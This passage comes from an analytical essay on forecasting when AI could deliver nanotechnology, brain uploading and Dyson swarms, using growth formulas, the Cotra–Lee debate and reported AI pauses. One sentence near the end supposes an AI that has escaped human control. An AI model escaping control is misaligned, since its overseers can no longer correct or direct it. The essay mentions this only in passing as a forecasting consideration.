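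Like a solar farm, a Dyson swarm would consist of many similar units, so engineers could correct a fault in the first thousand collectors when they built the next thousand. The first scan of a human brain would be more like a nuclear plant, because many specialised steps would all have to work together, and a serious mistake could ruin the only copy.

Average overruns are small compared with the disagreements about AI and technology. Adding 65% to Binder's optimistic six months for brain uploading gives about ten months, still far from Schons's two decades or more. The rare extreme overruns matter more. In Flyvbjerg's data, 18% of computing projects exceed their budgets by more than half, and those projects cost on average about five and a half times as much as planned. If the uploading schedule grew by the same factor, six months would become nearly three years.

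These figures describe projects that people planned and managed. AI might plan better, since it could study every earlier project and check thousands of possible failures in advance. But Flyvbjerg's projects mostly used existing technology. The first molecular factory would have no earlier projects to learn from, so its planners' estimates could be much further off.

### Expert forecasts that assume powerful AI

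Few of the numerical forecasts for these technologies assume a stated level of AI. Sandberg's and Schons's dates for brain emulation don't, so both are compatible with uploading soon after AGI. Snodin's low probability for nanotechnology by 2040 mainly reflects doubt about when AI will arrive.

The Metaculus question about Dyson swarms is properly conditional, but only 46 people had answered it, and Metaculus can't score them until five years after AGI. Muehlhauser considers weak incentives for accuracy a common problem in long-range forecasting, and they are especially weak here. The respondents' forecast of a 0.3% chance is still a useful warning that very short timelines are a minority view.

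### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

The debate between Cotra and Lee is more informative than a poll because each of them had to defend a number. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. They disagree about robot bodies, repairs, practical knowledge, and whether AI could bypass ordinary robots with some form of nanotechnology.

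Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not very useful yet mainly because their software is poor, which she believes was also true of self-driving cars. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up a fragile object without crushing it, which is harder for a robot than dancing. The interviewer, Clara Collier, raised the possibility that robots could make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, much as self-driving cars add radar and lidar to their cameras. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the machines they operate, perhaps with bigger knobs.

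Lee worries more about repair. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would not be worth using in most jobs, whereas a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts. For most tasks, a simpler machine is already cheaper and more durable than a humanoid if a person brings it parts and fixes it. Lee therefore expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. Automating the last few percent can be slow and hard to predict. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%.

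The work left for people would also be scattered across the world. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its tasks, that person has to be in Chile. Cotra thinks millions of AI-run machines might need only thousands of people, but Lee would expect them to need tens of millions.

This part of the disagreement matters less for building a Dyson swarm than the gap between ten and fifty years suggests. An economy where people do 1% of the work is not self-sufficient, but by Binder's reasoning about leftover human tasks, it could still grow up to 100-fold before labour ran short. Lee thinks that AI directing people through cameras and earpieces could, in theory, run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace everyone. Someone could accept his median of fifty years and still expect very fast industrial growth well before then.

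Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan have practical knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra replies that companies would have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge while the specialists were still there, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn an unfamiliar task from textbooks and by trial and error.

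Cotra's first reply answers the thought experiment well, because the experts in it disappear without warning, whereas AI and robots would work beside them during the ten years she is forecasting. But the reply depends on companies wanting to automate those particular jobs. Cotra argues that demand for AI chips gives them a strong reason to, because chip factories can't expand fast enough to meet it. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that most of the routine work is already automated and that the scarce input is expertise that is hard to write down. Cotra's second reply depends on how many trials the AI needs, since a failed production run in a chip factory takes time however fast the AI thinks.

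Cotra's argument relies on semi-biological replicators as well as humanoid robots, and she thinks it is hard to show that superintelligence has only a very low chance of creating the replicators she imagines. Lee grants that a smart enough AI would probably find some way to replace human bodies, but says it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop. He compares the problem to flight, where engineers can build airliners but are nowhere near building an artificial bird that flies as efficiently as a real one and lands on a branch.

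Cotra identifies a separate disagreement about how quickly AI far smarter than people could invent radically new technology. Lee's experience with delivery robots and self-driving cars is less relevant here, because both were attempts by human companies to improve known kinds of machine. Cotra has even less direct evidence, since nobody has observed research by a superintelligence. Cells prove that small self-copying machines are possible, but don't show how long it would take to design one that could run a mine or a chip factory.

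Both forecasters named evidence that could change their minds within two or three years. Cotra would look at improvements in robot hands, the number of humanoids produced and progress in general-purpose robot software. If that software stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Lee would also watch the number of humanoids, but above all their cost and how easily they can be repaired. If specialised machines took over much more of chip-making and power generation while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would count that as progress towards self-sufficiency, but Lee would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Neither gave a threshold, such as a million humanoids a year or a year of work between repairs, so they could look at the same figures in 2029 and still disagree about who had been right.

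## What happens when AI capabilities change during the work

Cotra and Lee both allow for AI and robots improving during the years they forecast. The formula T = S + W/E does not, because it keeps the number of effective experts at its starting value. This hardly matters for a project of a few months, but it is the method's main failure for a project that would take decades with the starting AI capabilities, where it can make the forecast ten or a hundred times too long.

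With a fixed level of AI, research time is proportional to the work, so a project ten times as hard takes ten times as long. Suppose instead that effort starts at A0 effective experts and grows at a steady rate g, reaching A0 × e^(gt) after t years. Adding up the effort from the start until time T gives the total work done by then:

A0 × (e^(gT) − 1)/g

The research is finished when this total equals W. Setting the two equal and solving for T gives

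T = ln(1 + gW/A0)/g

where ln is the natural logarithm. W/A0 is the time the research would take if AI never improved. If effort doubles every year, g is 0.693. For a project of 100 years at the starting level, gW/A0 is 69.3, the logarithm of 70.3 is 4.25, and dividing by 0.693 gives 6.1 years.

The table shows the research time in years for other cases.

| Time at the starting level | Effort doubles every 5 years | Every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months |
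|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 19 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 36 | 16.9 | 9.4 | 5.2 |

### Difficulty matters less and growth matters more

Projects finish closer together when effort grows. At a fixed level of AI, the easiest and hardest projects in the table finish 990 years apart. If effort doubles every year, they finish about six and a half years apart. A forecaster who underestimates the work tenfold is then wrong by at most 3.3 years, which is how long effort takes to grow tenfold.

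An error about the growth rate distorts the forecast more. If effort doubles every two years instead of every year, the 100-year project takes 10.3 years instead of 6.1. A forecaster could easily make this error by assuming that research speed rises in proportion to headcount. If it rises only with the square root of headcount, a workforce that doubles every year doubles the effective effort only every two years.

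By the same calculation, growing effort makes the wide uncertainty about a molecular factory's difficulty matter less. In the invented example, the factory needs between 10,000 and 10 billion expert-years of research, and a fixed million experts have a 45% chance of doing enough in five years. If their effort doubles every year, the chance rises to 61%. Over ten years, doubling raises the chance from 50% to 86%. But the factory also needs rounds of experiments done in sequence. If each round takes a week, the chance of finishing them in five years stays at 35% even when research effort doubles every year.

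Old forecasts of space travel show how much long extrapolations depend on the assumed growth rate. *Energy, Incessant Obsolescence, and the First Interstellar Missions* (Millis, 2011) extended the trend in world energy production, which grew by an average of 1.89% a year from 1980 to 2007. At that rate, humanity would produce as much power as the Sun in 3652. Raising the growth rate by one standard deviation moves the date to 2873, and lowering it by the same amount moves it to the year 21,272. At the average rate, reaching ten times as much power would take only about 123 more years.

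Millis's range is probably too wide, because it uses the variation from one year to the next. The average over 27 years is much more certain than the figure for any single year, and using the uncertainty in that average would give dates between about 3400 and 4000. But that narrower range assumes that the trend will last, and AI could change the trend.

No existing measurement gives g. METR's doubling time for time horizons and TasteVal's doubling time for experimental efficiency don't measure research speed directly. The direction of change is also uncertain. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI described how AI was speeding up its research, while its chief scientist said he hoped the industry would slow down.

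### Minimum physical time remains

Growth in research effort doesn't shorten S, but how much a delay adds to the total depends on when it comes. Suppose the 100-year project also needs five years of waiting. If the wait comes last, as a spacecraft's flight would, the total is 11.1 years. If it comes first, AI improves during the wait, so the research starts with 32 times the effort and takes 1.7 years, for a total of 6.7 years.

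Forecasters should therefore examine the physical steps near the end of a project most closely. In uploading, the mouse tests and the human scan come after much of the research, so better AI cannot make up for time lost in them. Such steps can reverse the order in which technologies arrive. If effort doubles yearly, a project that needs 10 years of research at the initial level of effort, followed by a five-year test, takes 8.0 years, while one that needs 100 years of research and has no physical delays takes 6.1.

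### Accelerating growth

Growth could also speed up, because better AI can do more of the research that improves AI. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economists' models of this process. In a standard model, an exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the search for more. Growth accelerates with a constant research staff if φ is above 1, but if φ is below 1, it slows unless the staff keeps expanding.

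If φ equals 2, technology might double in the first year, again in the next six months, and again in the next three months. All remaining doublings would happen before the end of the second year, when the model's output becomes infinite.

Historical evidence suggests that φ is much lower. A study that Trammell and Korinek cite estimates it at about −2, which means doubling the level of technology would cut the rate of progress to an eighth if the number of researchers stayed fixed. Progress has stayed fairly steady because the number of researchers has grown enormously.

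AI could make growth accelerate even with φ at −2, because factories could build more researchers. In one of the models, machines contribute to both goods and research, and growth accelerates if

λ/(1 − φ) + a > 1

Here λ measures how strongly research responds to extra machines, and a measures how strongly the production of goods does. If doubling the machines doubles the research, λ is 1 and the first term is one-third. Growth then accelerates only if a is greater than two-thirds, which in this kind of model means automating more than two-thirds of production tasks. By this calculation, automating research alone would not be enough, so a forecast of accelerating progress also depends on robots that can do production work.

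Acceleration can't continue without limit. If research effort follows the two-year pattern, doubling after one year, then after another six months, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, the 10-year project would finish about five days before the end of the second year, and the 100-year project less than a second before it. Finishing the 100-year project would require effort to grow by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. If the project began with a million effective experts and each used just one watt, the final workforce would need about 14 times the Sun's power output.

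Ordinary shortages would end the acceleration much earlier. In one case that Trammell and Korinek list, production needs land, which nothing else can easily replace. AI then does not change long-run growth, even if machines can replace all the workers.

A more realistic assumption is that growth is fast for a while and then stops. If effort doubles yearly for five years and then stays at 32 times its starting level, the 10-year project still takes 3.0 years and the 100-year project takes 6.7, but the 1,000-year project takes 35 years instead of 9.4. So arrival dates are close together only for technologies easy enough to finish before growth levels off.

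### When one technology speeds up another

Separate forecasts for nanotechnology, uploading and Dyson swarms ignore how each could help the others. Molecular factories might make better chips and brain scanners. Emulated scientists would add to the research workforce, and a swarm's power could run more AI. Binder's estimates for industry assume fixed technology, but he expects that assumption to hold for only a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones.

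This feedback can shorten S as well as W. Some methods of scanning a brain require slow chemical preparation, which sets a minimum time. If a molecular factory could make a device that recorded the brain without slicing it, that minimum would no longer apply.

The technologies' chances are not independent. Suppose nanotechnology has a 30% chance of arriving within ten years, and uploading has a 60% chance of arriving in that time if nanotechnology does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Uploading then has a 32% chance overall. The chance of getting both is 18%, compared with the roughly 10% you would get by multiplying the two overall chances.

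Projects to develop these technologies would also compete for resources. Binder expects that if AGI arrived now, investors would bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would at first raise the prices of physical goods. A laboratory that wanted 64,000 microscopes would compete with robot factories for motors and precision parts. In the first few years after AGI, this competition might delay uploading more than new technology sped it up.

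### When starting later means finishing sooner

A better method can make a plan obsolete while people are still carrying it out. In A. E. van Vogt's 1944 story *Far Centaurus*, travellers spend 500 years reaching another star and find that people who left later, in faster ships, have already settled there.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this problem an "incentive trap" and calculated when a crew should leave. If the journey would take τ years today and speeds double every h years, a crew that waits t years will arrive after a total of

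t + τ/2^(t/h)

years. Waiting a little longer postpones the departure but shortens the journey. At first the saving is larger. It becomes smaller than the delay once the journey takes less than h/ln 2 years, or about 1.44 doubling times, and the crew should leave at that point. With an assumed 1.4% annual growth in speed, Kennedy found that the earliest possible arrival at Barnard's Star, six light years away, was 712 years after 2006.

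Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, used a much faster growth rate. Top speeds doubled about every 15 years between an 1804 steam locomotive and Voyager 1 in 2015. At that rate, a journey of less than about 22 years is not worth postponing. A crew facing a 100-year journey should wait 33 years and then travel for 22, arriving after 55.

The trend starts with a locomotive that was slower than a galloping horse, which makes speeds seem to grow faster. Starting with the horse would lengthen the doubling time to about 21 years. The trend must also end as speeds approach the speed of light. For Alpha Centauri, about four light years away, Heller finds that once a probe can travel at about a fifth of the speed of light, there is no reason to wait for a faster one.

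#### Which projects should wait

The wait calculation applies to projects that must keep the equipment they start with. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues found the same result for computing. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a calculation that would take less than 26 months should begin immediately. One that would take 41.2 months should begin a year later on a new computer, and will finish about three months sooner than if it had begun immediately.

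In most AI research, by contrast, a project can switch to a better model without losing its earlier results. If the 100-year project had to keep its first AI system, then with yearly doubling it should wait 6.1 years before starting and work for 1.4 years, finishing after about 7.6. A project that kept upgrading could start immediately and finish in 6.1 years, almost exactly when the other should begin.

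A project that can switch to better AI along the way never finishes sooner by starting later, but it gains little from starting early. Delaying the research by two years would postpone the finish by only about three weeks, because better AI would quickly make up the lost work. Slow physical steps are the exception. A two-year animal experiment that is already worth doing should start at once, since waiting for better AI would add to the delay.

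Brain scanning combines both kinds of work. The tracing software can improve throughout the scan, but building a factory full of microscopes commits the project to one scanning method. Building 64,000 microscopes could be a mistake if a scanner ten times as fast seemed likely within months.

#### The risk of waiting

Waiting is also risky because AI may stop improving. Suppose the managers of the project that can't upgrade intend to wait 6.1 years, but AI stops improving after three, at eight times its starting level. Including the wait, they finish after 15.5 years if they notice and start then, or after 18.6 if they keep to the plan.

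Kennedy similarly argues that leaving early may be better if growth rates change. In a passage quoted on the website Centauri Dreams, he also advises against waiting for a single breakthrough, because overall growth combines progress in many fields. However, the top speeds in Heller's record jumped whenever a new kind of vehicle appeared. The proposed Starshot probes, small sails that lasers would push to a fifth of the speed of light, would be about 150 years ahead of his trend.

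Kennedy's advice still makes sense when nobody can say what the breakthrough would be. But when a specific better method already works in a laboratory, as with some faster microscopes, builders have a good reason to wait for it.

### Chips and robots that exist before the AI does

A forecast such as "nanotechnology six years after AGI" also depends on when AGI arrives. If the first AGI arrives three years later than expected, but the supply of chips that can run it doubles every year in the meantime, eight times as many copies could start work. The 100-year project would then take 3.3 years after AGI instead of 6.1, so it would finish on almost the same date.

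Robots could build up in the same way. Binder expects that if AGI arrived now, robot production would rise from near zero to tens of millions within a few years, while total industrial output would take several years to double. If production started at Cotra's figure of 10,000 humanoids a year and doubled annually for a decade before AGI arrived, it would reach about 10 million a year, and much of the early build-out would already be complete.

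There is a stronger case for expecting a large stock of chips before AGI arrives than a large stock of robots. Companies already buy chips to run less capable AI, but a robot has limited use until something can control it well. Lee's doubts about durability are another reason not to expect 10 million useful robots to exist when AGI arrives.

A stock of chips can also make progress sudden. In the earlier example with 20,000 expert-years of research, AI did 95% of the work and a thousand people needed a year for the rest. If a new model could do the remaining 5%, and the existing chips could run a million copies of it, the research time would fall from about a year to about a week. A smooth growth curve fitted to the years before that model would not predict the drop.

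### Pauses and withheld models

AI companies and governments can also slow growth deliberately. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, which also describes safety requirements that are slowing its releases.

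Short pauses hardly affect these forecasts. If AI stopped improving for a year in the middle of the 100-year project, but existing models kept working, the project would finish about ten and a half months later. A two-week pause would delay it by at most two weeks.

A permanent increase in computing needs can delay the project more than a temporary pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports the extra computing that OpenAI needs to monitor its riskiest work. If every part of the 100-year project needed 20% more computing, it would take about three months longer. That is about six times the delay from the two-week pause, but still small for a project that takes six years.

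A permanent halt would have a far larger effect. If AI stopped improving after three years of yearly doubling, the 100-year project would take 14 years in total and the 1,000-year project would take 127. After the halt, the fixed-capability formula would be correct again.

A nanotechnology project can change supplier when one company pauses, if competitors keep improving their models and sell access to them. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

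A model can also exist without being available to the people who need it. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). This gap was short, since a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

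The US government has also restricted access to models. In June, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). Days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government placed temporary export controls on it, according to Binder.

A conditional forecast should specify whether it counts time from when a company trains the AI or from when laboratories and factories can use it. With yearly doubling, a project that always used models a year behind the best would finish about a year late. A ban on using advanced AI for molecular machines could delay that technology indefinitely without affecting Dyson swarms.

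### Does self-improving AI make the calculations pointless?

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* makes a more general objection to calculations about bottlenecks. It replies to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world slowly, and predicts that AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years. The resulting models would be capable enough to make all "well it can't possibly do this" calculations "moot".

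Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It sees no reason why AI could not learn from as little experience as people do, or less.

This is a good argument against treating today's number of experiments as a fixed requirement. AI that learned more from each trial would need fewer rounds, which would reduce both W and S. But it could not shorten twenty hours of driving or make Mercury radiate more heat at 1,000 kelvin. It could choose small asteroids instead of Mercury, and a forecaster would then have to calculate the limits of that plan.

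The objection also weakens the case for short timelines, because if we can't calculate what self-improving AI will be unable to do, we also can't calculate that it will build molecular factories within two years. The AI Futures Project itself accepts that AI faces more barriers where it needs new robots and rebuilt factories, though it doesn't think these barriers are insurmountable.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Denain and Ho answer the related objection about modelling superintelligence by arguing that a billion much smarter AIs could surely build whatever a billion expert-level AIs could. Economists reason this way when they assume AI that only matches people and conclude that the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year.

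A forecast that assumes a fixed level of AI sets an upper limit on how long a project will take, but no lower limit. If expert-level AI could finish a project in ten years, the actual time could be nine years or nine weeks. The limit may also be too high to be useful. A forecast of 100 years would still be a correct upper limit if AI kept improving and the project took six.

#### When smarter AI could be slower

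Even the upper limit holds only if resources stay the same. Suppose a project has a million chips and each expert-level AI needs one. The 20,000 expert-years of research would then take about a week. If a smarter AI did the work of ten experts but needed 1,000 chips, the project could run the equivalent of only 10,000 experts, and the research would take two years. The builders could avoid this by running the older model, if it were still available.

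A more capable AI might also have less access to equipment. A government might let an expert-level AI run a chemistry laboratory but refuse to let a superintelligence do so. "Smarter" also has to mean at least as good at every necessary task, but Denain and Ho raise the possibility that a superintelligence would have uneven strengths and weaknesses. One that was brilliant at physics but poor at controlling robots might build a factory more slowly than a billion ordinary experts.

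The last condition is that somebody still wants the technology. The owners of a superintelligence might use it for weapons or medicine instead, and an AI that had escaped human control might not try to upload anyone. Denain and Ho's argument is about what AIs could build, so a forecast of what they will build has to estimate the likelihood of these choices separately.

### Repairing the method

A forecaster can deal with most of these problems by making several capability assumptions instead of one. The table does this for the 100-year project and adds two years of unavoidable testing at the end.

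| What happens to research effort | Years until the technology works |
|---|---|
| It stays at the starting level | 102 |
| It doubles yearly for three years, then stops growing | 16 |
| It doubles yearly throughout | 8.1 |
| It doubles every six months throughout | 5.6 |
| It is unlimited from the first day | 2 |

The last row is a lower limit for any AI, unless someone finds a way to shorten or avoid the testing. Keeping the two years separate lets a critic challenge the physics without arguing about AI. A forecaster can also give each path a probability. If the first two paths have a combined chance of 40%, the technology has a 60% chance of arriving within ten years.

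Forecasters should also vary the starting level of AI and the supply of robots. For each path, they should explain why effort grows, for example because of more chips or better models, and what would eventually stop the growth. They should also specify whether other new technologies may help, since those might remove the need for a two-year test.

The forecaster should decide in advance what evidence would change the forecast. A halt of more than six months at all the leading AI companies, or a new law that kept advanced AI out of laboratories, would be a reason to give more weight to the slower paths. A demonstration of a method that avoids the final testing would be a reason to recalculate the lower limit.

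The share of the research already completed is a poor guide to how long the rest will take. With effort doubling yearly, the 100-year project would be only about 4% complete after two years. Someone who assumed that progress would continue at the same average rate would expect the research to take 46 years in total, but it would actually be finished in just over four more. Research effort is a better measure, because on this path it should have quadrupled in those first two years.
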